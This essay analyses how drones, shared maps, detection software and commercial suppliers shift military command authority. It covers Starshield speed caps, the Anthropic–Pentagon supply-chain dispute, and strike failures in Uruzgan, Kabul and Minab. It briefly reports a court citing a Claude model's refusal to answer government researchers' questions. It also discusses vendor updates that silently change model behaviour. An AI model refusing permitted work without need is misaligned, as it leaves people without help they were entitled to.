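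Vesti.bg's *Иновациите на бойното поле* (2026) summarises an article for West Point's Modern War Institute in which Roger McDermott doubts that better pictures let headquarters control every action at the front. Drones and networks have changed what commanders see and how fast they communicate, but frightened, exhausted soldiers still have to carry out the orders. McDermott draws on Alexander Svechin, a Russian theorist who commanded a regiment in the First World War and thought a regimental commander had to translate his superiors' plans into "the language of life". A general watching drone footage can see that a platoon has stopped without knowing that its sergeant is dead and the new men won't move without him.

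### Authority in the drone command post

The case for a downward shift is better documented. James Andreasen saw parts of the Ukrainian system while assigned to the American assistance group for Ukraine. His *Borrow What Works* (2026) describes an operator with 30 live feeds on his screen, chosen from a larger pool by unit and area. After software marks a vehicle in another crew's video and someone confirms it, a nearby unit can attack at once because its local commander has already delegated the authority.

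According to Andreasen, the usual American procedure sends the report up to an intelligence section, which validates it. A headquarters then gives it a priority, another cell assigns a weapon, and the order comes back down. If each of the four stages takes three minutes, the vehicle has 12 minutes to leave. Andreasen wants the US Army to copy the Ukrainian method. In his example, that method works as intended, with a correct alarm, an available weapon and no dispute about whose target it is.

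A New York Times report, retold in Dnes.bg's *Украйна има ново оръжие* (2026), gives a less tidy example. Soldiers of the First Assault Regiment, watching from an underground command post, saw a Russian soldier running along a tree line. The duty officer typed in the Russian's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the map of every unit nearby. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer passed the position and the video to drone crews from two other units.

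The duty officer could bring in those crews without sending a request through a higher headquarters. But he was in a regimental command post, and the infantry nearest the Russian soldier play no part in the account. If this is typical, authority has moved from both the higher staffs and the trenches to the command posts that receive the drone video.

In Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони*, Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, contrasts the wide access to DELTA with the narrower access that American soldiers have to comparable systems. Wide access helps a junior commander whether or not he has the authority to attack. If he can see that a neighbouring company has already reported a vehicle, he needn't send his own drone to look for it. But every additional user is another person whose tablet the enemy might capture, which is a reason to restrict access.

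A brigade commander can give all his companies the same map of targets and still decide who may attack which targets, and with what weapons. For example, he might let companies attack any vehicle in their own area with their own FPV drones, but require his approval to fire the brigade's few rockets so that no company uses them up on trucks.

This kind of delegation also depends on a good deal of central direction. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (2026), Noah Sylvia credits Ukraine's success less to artificial intelligence than to integrating its systems and data under a strong authority. He found that because the Ukrainian forces are decentralised, it is often hard to get reliable data even for a routine picture of the battlefield. If every brigade picked its own map, each could decide quickly, but few could see what the others knew. In August 2025 the defence minister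 ordered all levels to use DELTA, which removed that choice from commanders but made many of their other decisions easier.

### The exercise in Estonia

In May 2025 a Ukrainian team played the enemy in Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia. Radio Svoboda, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the team of about ten people notionally destroyed 17 vehicles and hit 30 other targets in half a day, or about one target every eight minutes if half a day means six hours.

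The story has grown in retelling. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of War Is Now*, an opinion article from March 2026, says ten drone operators using DELTA defeated two NATO battalions within hours. Radio Svoboda attributes the loss of two battalions to the whole opposing force over a day. Radio Svoboda's version fits the numbers better, because 17 vehicles would be only part of one mechanised battalion's fleet.

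The hits were also simulated. An estimated 60 to 80 percent of FPV drones fail to reach their targets in combat. At that rate, 47 attempted attacks would produce between 9 and 19 real hits. How much this lowers the score depends on whether the umpires already allowed for jamming and misses.

The exercise that people cite as evidence for DELTA tested several things at once. The Ukrainians brought software, drones and several years of practice, and their opponents may have been bad at hiding. A fairer test would have the same crews fly twice, once with the shared map and once reporting by radio. NATO units can also learn. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Commander Shares How His Unit Countered Ukrainian Drones During Exercises* (2026) describes an American cavalry company that faced Ukrainian drones at Hohenfels, Germany, in August 2026.

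Despite these reservations, ten people found and notionally attacked 47 targets without a large staff behind each decision. That supports the claim that a small team with its own sensors can now do work that used to need a headquarters.

### From foot scouts to drone crews

The teams that own these sensors have largely taken over the work of scouts. In May 2026 Lee told ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast that a forward line of drone teams had replaced the forward line of troops on Ukrainian maps. Infantrymen in some brigades spend at least three months at the front, often six or nine. They stay mostly underground and can't patrol because they can barely leave their cellars. Drones bring nearly all their food and ammunition, and some of the men have to walk 25 kilometres to reach their positions.

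Drone crews work further back, in layers. *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble* (2026), by Xen and Creedican, places the quadcopter crews of infantry battalions 3 to 10 kilometres behind the front. Dedicated drone battalions sit 10 to 20 kilometres back and usually reach up to 80 kilometres, sometimes up to 300. Xen is an anonymous American special operations veteran who fought alongside Ukrainian forces, and he and Creedican both want the United States to rebuild its army around drones.

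A patrol leader on foot chose where to look and what to report, and his commander usually learned the rest only when he came back. A drone crew's superiors can watch the flight live and tell the pilot when to turn. The pilot may therefore have less freedom than the patrol leader had, even in a small unit with its own aircraft.

A drone also can't question a villager or search a cellar, and fog can stop it from seeing the ground. A commander who disbands his last foot patrol to free soldiers to fly drones loses the patrol's ability to do this work, and may notice only when bad weather arrives and nobody in the battalion still knows how to patrol.

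Another problem is deciding which units should own longer-range drones. Lee recommends that the US Marine Corps give Hornet drones to battalions and smaller Bumblebees to companies, and give up something else to make room for them. Michael Kofman, another American analyst, said in a later episode of ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that Hornets normally strike 100 to 150 kilometres deep. Xen and Creedican propose battalions of 50 to 100 drones that would find and attack their own targets up to 300 kilometres away.

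A battalion's staff knows its own few kilometres of front well, but it probably doesn't know whether a fuel depot 200 kilometres away is already on another unit's target list, or whether an intelligence service is intercepting radio traffic there and wants the depot left alone. The further a unit's drones reach, the more its decisions affect other people's plans, so long-range drones need tighter limits or better information from above even if a lieutenant can fly them. Ukraine has added headquarters as well as drone crews. Lee discusses how its brigade-only model broke down and the army then introduced corps above the brigades.

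### What the software puts in front of a commander

Someone has to choose how confident detection software must be before it raises an alarm, and this choice affects which vehicles a commander hears about. Suppose an hour of video from one sector contains 20 vehicles. At a low threshold, the software flags 18 of them and raises 162 false alarms. At a high threshold, it flags 12 and raises 18 false alarms. One analyst can check 60 alarms an hour.

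| Threshold | Alarms | Vehicles flagged | Found by one analyst | Found by three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| High | 30 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

When one analyst checks alarms in random order, the low threshold flags more vehicles, but the commander hears about only six because the analyst gets through a third of the list. With three analysts, the low threshold is clearly better. The right setting therefore depends on staffing, which the software supplier can't know in advance. A brigade that never changes the factory setting has left this decision to the supplier, probably without noticing.

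Sorting the alarms by confidence solves part of the problem, since the analyst starts with the clearest ones. But it also pushes well-camouflaged vehicles to the bottom of the list, and a vehicle the enemy took care to hide may matter most. A commander who knows how the list works can correct for this, for example by having one analyst start from the bottom.

People still make most of these choices in Ukraine. Kofman estimates that 99 percent of systems there are "at best semi-autonomous". Andreasen's operator picks his own 30 feeds, and a person classifies each object. Sylvia found that AI does mostly narrow tasks, such as tracking an object in video or helping a drone navigate. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets could in theory fire at drones autonomously, but crews rarely if ever let them. Technicians told Sylvia that the function was immature because they lacked good training data. Ukrainian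 staffs are also trying out software that proposes courses of action, but it is useful only where the data feeds are good and the officers know the model's limits.

AI models could gain influence over decisions even without becoming more autonomous. In "Tolstoy's Complaint", an essay in a 2025 Modern War Institute collection, Theo Lipsky argues that if commanders at every level consult the same model, the army has centralised its judgement in that model, even though each commander still formally decides for himself.

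Suppose ten company commanders each meet the same kind of dummy tank, and each has a 10 percent chance of taking it for a real one. If they judge independently, the chance that five or more are fooled is about 0.16 percent. If they all follow one model with the same 10 percent chance of error, all ten are fooled together 10 percent of the time. On average one commander in ten makes the mistake either way, but with a shared model the brigade might fire all its ammunition at dummies on the same morning. An enemy who learns which dummy works can also make many more like it.

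Shared maps and manuals have the same drawback, and armies accept it because they need common standards. Lipsky concedes that a universal coach might do no more harm than a universal compass if it didn't make things up. His objection therefore applies least to navigation and vehicle counts, which crews can check, and most to predictions of the enemy's next move.

### Points for hits

Ukraine's points scheme, in which units exchange verified hits for equipment, influences crews without giving them orders. Different targets earn different numbers of points.

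A crew that wanted as many points as possible would look at points per drone rather than points per target. Suppose a truck earned 12 points and took four drones to hit, while a soldier earned eight and took two. Trucks would then bring three points per drone and soldiers four, so the crew would do better to hunt soldiers. If officials raised the truck to 20 points, it would bring five per drone, and the same crew would do better to wait beside a road. Whoever sets the values could redirect thousands of crews this way without consulting their commanders. (These point values are invented.)

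It is harder to establish whether crews really behave like this. Many crews don't choose their targets. The First Assault Regiment's duty officer gave his crews a target, and they would have flown at it however many points it was worth. Points matter more when a crew patrolling an area sees several targets at once, or when a commander can choose where to send his drones.

The published totals allow a weak test of whether a quota changes what crews attack. In Brovdi's Unmanned Systems Forces, which have both points and a quota for hits on people, people made up just under 30 percent of hits after 11 months. In DELTA's count for all the armed forces, they made up about 29 percent of results. If the quota had a strong effect, Brovdi's share should be clearly different, and it isn't. But the periods differ, the national count includes his units, and his crews might have attacked fewer people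 without the quota. The comparison also can't show the effect of the points, since everyone in it can earn them.

A change in the values would offer a much better test. Analysts could compare what crews chose in the month before the change and the month after, using only flights on which both a truck and a soldier were visible. Without that restriction, a rise in hits on soldiers might only mean that the Russians had begun to attack on foot more often.

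The scheme probably affects supply more reliably than it affects target choice. If one unit in a busy sector makes 40 confirmed hits in a month and another in a quiet sector makes 10, and each hit earns one drone, the first unit gets 30 more drones than the second the next month. This rewards skill and gives equipment to crews that use it, but it also favors crews that happen to face more Russians. A general who expects the next attack in the quiet sector has to send drones there outside the scheme.

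### Suppliers of communications

A supplier can restrict a military's drones overnight, as Ukrainian crews found on 13 October 2026. That night Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, began cutting the connection of anything flying faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The cap ended on 24 October but returned in November, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). By the end of November it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory.

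Crews near the front noticed little, because most short-range drones use radio or fibre-optic cable. The cap mainly hurt attack drones that fly 50 to 300 kilometres behind Russian lines and interceptors that chase jet-powered Russian drones. Some units lost their connections at speeds below the official limit, and Kofman says links became unstable from about 130 kilometres an hour. Some heavy drones can't fly that slowly.

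A drone flying at the cap of 160 kilometres an hour takes 56 minutes to reach a target 150 kilometres away, while one flying twice as fast takes 28. In that time, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 37 kilometres instead of 19. Slower drones are also much easier to catch. Russia's Sokol-I interceptor flies at 150 kilometres an hour, so it could overtake a drone whose pilot was holding it at 130 to keep his connection.

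In Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, Vladyslav Oliinyk, an officer in a drone battalion, says his unit can no longer carry out some missions and that slow drones are easier to intercept. Crews often need more drones for each target. Oliinyk still gives the orders, and his team disabled a Russian armoured vehicle under the limits, but he now has fewer possible attacks to choose from.

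Reconnaissance suffered less, as far as the reports show. A winged drone that cruises at 80 kilometres an hour stays well below the cap. But Kofman also says that on the first night links barely worked at half the official limit, or about 80 kilometres an hour. A stricter cap could therefore also blind reconnaissance crews that fly their drones by satellite.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the Starshield limits. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Washington controls Starshield, while secretary of state Marco Rubio says it was Musk's decision. Mint reports that Musk ordered the October limits. According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), President Zelenskyy told reporters that SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue, which he did not believe. In Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026), he calls the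 limits systematic and says some Russian strikes got through because interceptors could not fly fast enough. Kofman adds that the Ukrainians did not know what Washington wanted in exchange. An officer can appeal against a general's order, but can hardly negotiate over a limit that neither the company nor the government admits setting.

The cap gives Ukraine a strong reason to put more autonomy on board its drones. Sylvia mentions that simple AI models already help drones navigate where Starlink doesn't work. With more autonomy, Ukraine would depend less on SpaceX, but its commanders would have less chance to intervene after launch.

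### Suppliers of software

A company that supplies detection or planning software can limit a force in less visible ways. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use "decision sovereignty" to mean a state's ability to keep control over a decision process that contains commercial models. They divide it into six elements, which would mean the following for a brigade with purchased detection software.

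| Element | Question for the brigade |
|---|---|
| Policy | May an unchecked alarm go on the shared map? |
| Routing | Which model or analyst gets the video, and who takes over if the model fails? |
| Version | Can the brigade keep last month's model if the new one does worse? |
| Constraints | Who decides what the software refuses to do? |
| Audit | Can officers find out later why the software ranked one target above another? |
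| Action | Who gives final approval? |

Public debate concentrates on final approval. Wei and Shu point out that a person can approve every action and still have little control if the supplier determines the options he sees. Even a supplier with no bad intentions can write restrictions into the model or its terms of use, change the model in an update, or withdraw it. It can also withhold the information that officers would need to understand a refusal. Staff may also slowly adapt their habits to whatever the product does well.

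Suppose an update to the detection software raises the share of vehicles it finds on open ground from 80 to 90 percent but lowers the share it finds in woods from 70 to 50 percent. If 80 percent of the vehicles in the test set are in the open, the overall score rises from 78 to 82 percent, and the supplier can honestly advertise an improvement. For a brigade in a forest, where 80 percent of the vehicles are among trees, the score drops from 72 to 58 percent. If the supplier installs the update automatically, vehicles will disappear from the brigade's map, and the brigade may take this for a Russian withdrawal.

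Wei and Shu want the state to own the layer that routes tasks, applies limits, keeps records and authorises action, with commercial models as replaceable parts inside it. This would let the forest brigade go back to the old version. The approach works only if a replacement exists and the staff have practised with it, and Ukraine has no replacement for Starshield that is as cheap and widespread. The argument is conceptual, and the paper promotes Wei and Shu's own design, whose inner workings they keep secret.

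A state that owns its software can still depend on others. Ukraine's defence ministry develops DELTA itself, but Sylvia reports that the ministry hosts the platform mainly on large cloud infrastructure outside the country, with some urgent functions running locally. Hosting abroad makes the servers harder for Russian missiles to reach but puts part of the system under foreign law.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

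The main recent dispute over such limits concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, defence secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, barring its products from Pentagon contracts.

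Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for the Pentagon. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

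The majority's reasoning bears on suppliers' control. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) also lists as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear deaths if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. It held that the law required no hostile intent, and the dissenter disagreed on this point.

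The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and read unclear points in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not find that Claude would fail in combat. The reported refusals concerned researchers' questions, and Anthropic later resolved the problem. Most commercial software vendors also send updates, so the court's reasoning could apply to them too.

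The case was still open in November. Anthropic had requested a rehearing in October (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and on 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned contractors who rely on Claude of legal risk and disruption.

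Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in a brief that MeriTalk describes. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination and supplied the reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban.

The Pentagon argues that a software company shouldn't decide which lawful operations go ahead, because an elected government is accountable for its wars and the company is not. But a supplier's refusal can stop a government from doing something dangerous that the law doesn't yet address. Wei and Shu's design would give this power to the state, so protection against dangerous uses would depend largely on how well the state limits its own forces.

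The Pentagon was also in a much stronger position than Ukraine. It could exclude its supplier and look for another, though it would lose the model. Ukraine couldn't drop Starshield without grounding many of its mid-range drones.

### Commanding machines by intent

Mission command between people still seems to work when everyone shares the same picture. Andreasen's local commander delegates before the target appears, and McDermott considers delegation essential because links fail and situations change faster than headquarters can respond. It is less clear whether a commander can give a machine an aim and limits, as with a human subordinate, and let it choose the method.

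Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that he can, at least in part. Many people in the debate on military robots demand "meaningful human control", a phrase they think assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who supervises every step. Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which the commander sets the purpose, method, end state, constraints and acceptable risk, and the machine works within them. They illustrate the idea with a fictional operation.

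A commander who can't reach a drone in flight controls it only through the instructions he gave before launch, so there is a strong practical case for writing them down. Doing so also forces him to settle questions whose answers an experienced lieutenant would have guessed, such as whether the drone should risk interception for a better picture.

Hepworth and colleagues also compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and their answer for several is "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role. Initiative shows why. Suppose a commander wants to know whether enemy armour can reach a village before dawn, and tells a lieutenant to look for tanks on the road. The lieutenant sees no tanks, but he sees engineers building a bridge across the river and reports it at once because he knows why the commander asked. A drone with the same orders and a detector trained on vehicles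 might fly over the bridge and report an empty road, misleading the commander even though it followed its instructions exactly.

Better software might recognise that the bridge matters. But software that interprets a commander's purpose also makes choices its users can't fully predict, and this trade-off is behind the British distinction between automated and autonomous systems. A commander can trust a simple drone to follow his written instructions, and perhaps a more sophisticated one to carry out his intent. He would need long experience with the more sophisticated drone to tell when it had misinterpreted his intent, and a software update could make that experience worthless.

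Accountability is harder still when a commander delegates authority to a machine. A lieutenant has to account for how he used delegated authority, and fear of a court martial gives him a reason to be careful, which a machine doesn't have. When a machine replaces the lieutenant, the commander is the only person in the chain of command who answers for the result, although he may understand the machine less well than he understood the lieutenant.

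Antonio Salinas and David Gioe raise a different objection in the same Modern War Institute collection as Lipsky. They fear that decision software will favour options that are likely to succeed, and that commanders will find it hard to overrule, especially if a failed gamble would hurt their careers. They cite the Athenian charge at Marathon, a bayonet charge at Gettysburg and the Normandy landings as risks that software would have advised against. All three succeeded, which is partly why people remember them, and a fair test would also count the bold attacks that failed. Salinas and Gioe acknowledge that better information may give a commander the confidence to take a risk he would otherwise avoid.

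Lipsky would restrict AI to simple, repetitive tasks and have officers first learn to plan without it. He also suggests giving leaders deliberately faulty models in field exercises and grading them on whether they notice. He takes the idea from George Marshall, who handed out bad maps at the US Army's Infantry School between the world wars. For a reconnaissance unit, an instructor could add to the shared map a column of tanks that no drone had filmed, and time how long it takes someone to ask which flight found it.

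## What a human can check before a strike

An officer who approves an attack has to know what the target is, where it is, which civilians are near it, and whether that information is still current. Live drone video is usually current, but it often doesn't show who or what the target is. An entry in a target database can correctly describe what a building was used for ten years ago but be out of date. American forces have killed civilians through both kinds of error. In Afghanistan, drone crews followed cars for hours and misjudged who was in them. In the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, missiles hit a primary school that the target records still listed as part of a naval base.

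### What approval requires

American doctrine puts most of the checking before the commander's decision. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes a six-phase cycle. The commander sets the aims, the staff develops and ranks targets, the staff matches weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. In the second phase, target development, the staff must confirm that each target is a lawful military objective. Doctrine requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so officers may not simply accept a database's existing label. A military lawyer takes part at each level of command.

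In recent years, US forces had also begun using teams that advise on a target's civilian surroundings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026).

If an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander all rely on the same database entry, their reviews are not independent checks, and an error in the entry gets past all three. Just Security argues that the lawyers' review of the Minab strike would not have exposed the mistake if it relied on the old label.

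Overhead video adds a separate source, but it answers some of the officer's questions much better than others.

| Question | What overhead video can show | What it cannot show | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Shape, size, movement, sometimes a weapon | What a driver intends, or what a building is used for inside | Intercepted messages, informants, public records |
| Where is it? | Its position beside roads and buildings | Exact coordinates, if the drone has misjudged its own position | A satellite image with the same landmarks |
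| Who is near it? | People in the open | People indoors, in cars or under trees | Maps of schools and clinics, knowledge of daily routines |
| Is this still true? | What is there now | What happened before the drone arrived | The date of every other source |

Suppose a crew is checking whether a building is a school. If the pupils are outdoors for one hour of a six-hour school day, a picture taken at a random moment of that day has a one in six chance of showing them. An empty yard is therefore weak evidence that there are no children. A playground or painted sports field is better evidence of children, because it stays visible during lessons.

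How quickly information goes out of date depends on the target. The position of an armoured vehicle at a tree line may be useless after five minutes. A barracks stays in the same place for decades, but its use can change, and an officer who checks only the location will not notice the change.

### Ten minutes or one

All this checking takes time, and software can propose targets much faster than people can examine them. Suppose ten officers each work 600 minutes a day, for a total of 6,000 minutes. With 600 proposed targets a day, they can spend ten minutes on each. If new software raises the number to 6,000, they have one minute for each.

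Suppose also that 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, and that an officer catches 90 percent of the errors in ten minutes but only 30 percent in one minute.

| | 600 proposals | 6,000 proposals, all checked | 6,000 proposals, 600 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per check | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong proposals among those checked | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 27 | 90 | 27 |
| Wrong targets approved | 3 | 210 | 3 |

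Proposals have risen tenfold, but wrong approvals have risen seventyfold. Officers can avoid this by letting the other 5,400 proposals wait, so fast software does not force them to check badly. Checking suffers when a commander treats unexamined proposals as a backlog to clear, or promises his superiors more strikes than his staff can examine properly.

The example also assumes that the ten officers can divide the list. If one commander has to approve every target himself, he has one minute for each of 600 proposals or six seconds for each of 6,000, however many people prepared the files. In that time he can only check whether the preparation looks complete.

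In November 2023 the Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or about 429 a day. At that rate, the ten officers in the example would have had 14 minutes for each target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts examine targets independently. At 20 seconds each, ten officers could check 18,000 targets a day. If the magazine's account is right, the rate of attack alone may not explain such short checks, although the number of officers who did them is not public.

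The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives no more exact figure for the war with Iran than the "thousands" in its title. The opening campaign lasted nearly six weeks, so a total of 4,000 targets, for example, would have averaged about 100 a day. Ten officers working ten-hour days could then have spent an hour on each target. But they would have had less time in the first days, when staffs were hurrying to fill the target lists.

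Neither count measures the work of approval directly. Reviewers may have rejected many proposals that never became strikes, and one target can receive several attacks. An officer can also check a fixed target, such as a naval base, years before a war, but a moving one, such as a truck, only after someone finds it. Kaine (2026), a US senator's letter to the defence secretary, refers to preselected lists for the first strikes on Iran. For those sites, the time available on the day mattered less than whether anybody had rechecked them in the years before.

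### Uruzgan and Kabul

Two earlier strikes came after hours of live video, so neither crew lacked a current picture.

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were operating near the village of Khod in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province when an aircraft crew noticed vehicles moving before dawn. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for about three and a half hours. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent text messages reporting what they saw.

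The Predator crew and the analysts in Florida saw more than 20 people, some of whom got out of their vehicles to pray, and objects that might have been rifles. They inferred that the people were fighters trying to outflank the special forces. Intercepted radio talk about insurgents gathering made this seem more likely. The analysts also reported children. The crew doubted it, and the analysts later changed their description to adolescents. By the time the ground commander approved the attack, he believed that the vehicles held only men of fighting age.

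By then the vehicles had turned away and were about 12 kilometres from the troops they supposedly threatened. American helicopters fired on them and stopped when the crews noticed women among the survivors. Nobody found weapons. The strike killed 15 or 16 people by one American count and 23 according to Afghan elders.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the American inquiry, blamed inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew, which had played down signs that the passengers were civilians. He also criticised the headquarters above the ground commander, where officers had the information but did not analyse it properly or question the plan. The video gave serious reason to doubt that the passengers were fighters. The analysts reported this doubt, but it was stated less strongly each time someone passed it on.

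The Kabul strike came on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that another attacker might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours while its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, made stops and loaded containers. They thought the containers held explosives, but Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying water. After he drove into the courtyard of his home, they fired a missile from a Reaper drone, killing him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

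Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily have missed it at the time. He recommended, among other things, that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the team's conclusions.

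A long watch can strengthen a wrong conclusion if viewers count the same clue several times. Suppose the odds that a white car belongs to the attacker are initially 1 to 1,000, and the driver makes six stops that each look suspicious. If an attacker makes a suspicious-looking stop 90 percent of the time and an innocent driver does so 20 percent of the time, each stop multiplies the odds by 4.5. If the stops are independent, all six together raise the odds to about 8.3 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

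But an aid worker may load containers at every stop for the same innocent reason. In that case, the second stop adds almost no evidence to the first. If all six stops count as one clue, the odds are only 4.5 to 1,000, or less than half a percent. Eight hours of footage can therefore contain very little evidence about who is driving. Calling the organisation that owned the car might have provided more, but it could also have warned a real attacker.

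### The school in Minab

The Minab school was a fixed building whose use had changed years before it was hit. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, three missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. According to Just Security, after the first impact the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in the war.

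Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two death tolls for the strike. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' navy, which still used other buildings on the block. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. The watchtowers were gone, someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had also been visible online for years.

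Preliminary findings became public within two weeks. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited two people briefed on the findings, who said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

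#### Several missed chances to correct the record

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry, and Kaine complains in his letter that the school kept being "revalidated" as a legitimate target. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old.

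The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated data was also a familiar problem, since some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

Both databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of them said the motive was "expediency". Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the same sources considered this decision a direct cause of the strike on the school.

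These accounts are compatible, but they describe different failures. The specific 2019 note apparently never reached the commanders, though they did receive general warnings about the database. They may therefore have known that they could not rely on the building's record without knowing that the building was a school. That was reason enough to look at a recent picture before approving the attack.

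According to the Turkish news site Harici, analysts updating records gave priority to moving targets likely to be struck first and to places that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed facilities were a lower priority, and nobody updated the record of the one near the school. It makes sense to update the record of an air defence launcher first, because the launcher can drive away. But an old record of a fixed site is also dangerous, because the missile will hit the building no matter who now uses it.

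Suppose 1 percent of the 2,000 military buildings on a list change to civilian use each year. After seven years without updates, about 136 entries are wrong. At five minutes per entry, ten analysts working ten-hour days could compare the whole list with recent satellite images in less than two days. They would need 20 days if they spent an hour on each building. The five-minute check would find fences and playgrounds but miss a clinic that had moved into an unmarked barracks. A staff with only two days could do the short check on every building and keep the longer one for buildings that had visibly changed.

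#### Reconnaissance, old data or software

The evidence points most strongly to old data and to commanders who accepted it. Commercial satellites had photographed the fence and the sports field. Reconnaissance failed at the next step, because the entry that officers used was never updated to reflect those images.

A recent satellite image would have been enough to show the planners that the school building no longer belonged to the base. A drone overhead that morning might also have shown children arriving. Just Security says the enemy could not deny access to Minab, but that is doubtful for slow aircraft, given how many Reapers the United States later lost over Iran.

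The role of software is less clear. In the early investigation, officials said an error by an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites a later Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on artificial intelligence had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The article's one-sentence summary of the Bloomberg investigation does not identify the system or explain what people relied on it to do.

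"Over-reliance" could mean at least three things. Image software might have classified the school as a military building. Just Security considers it possible that a program copied the old label from the database into a list of targets, which would have made the error look like a new finding. Or software might have produced proposals faster than officers could examine them, as in the time budget. Better training images would help with the first problem but not the second, which would require every proposal to show the date of its oldest essential fact. The third would require more reviewers or fewer targets. It is premature to call Minab a failure of artificial intelligence until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

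On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

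The accounts by Cohen and Just Security mention no such commander. Both versions could be true if the building was already on a list and a tip about the commander gave the attack more urgency. A recent tip about a person can also make an officer think an old record of a building is current, even if the tip contains nothing new about the building.

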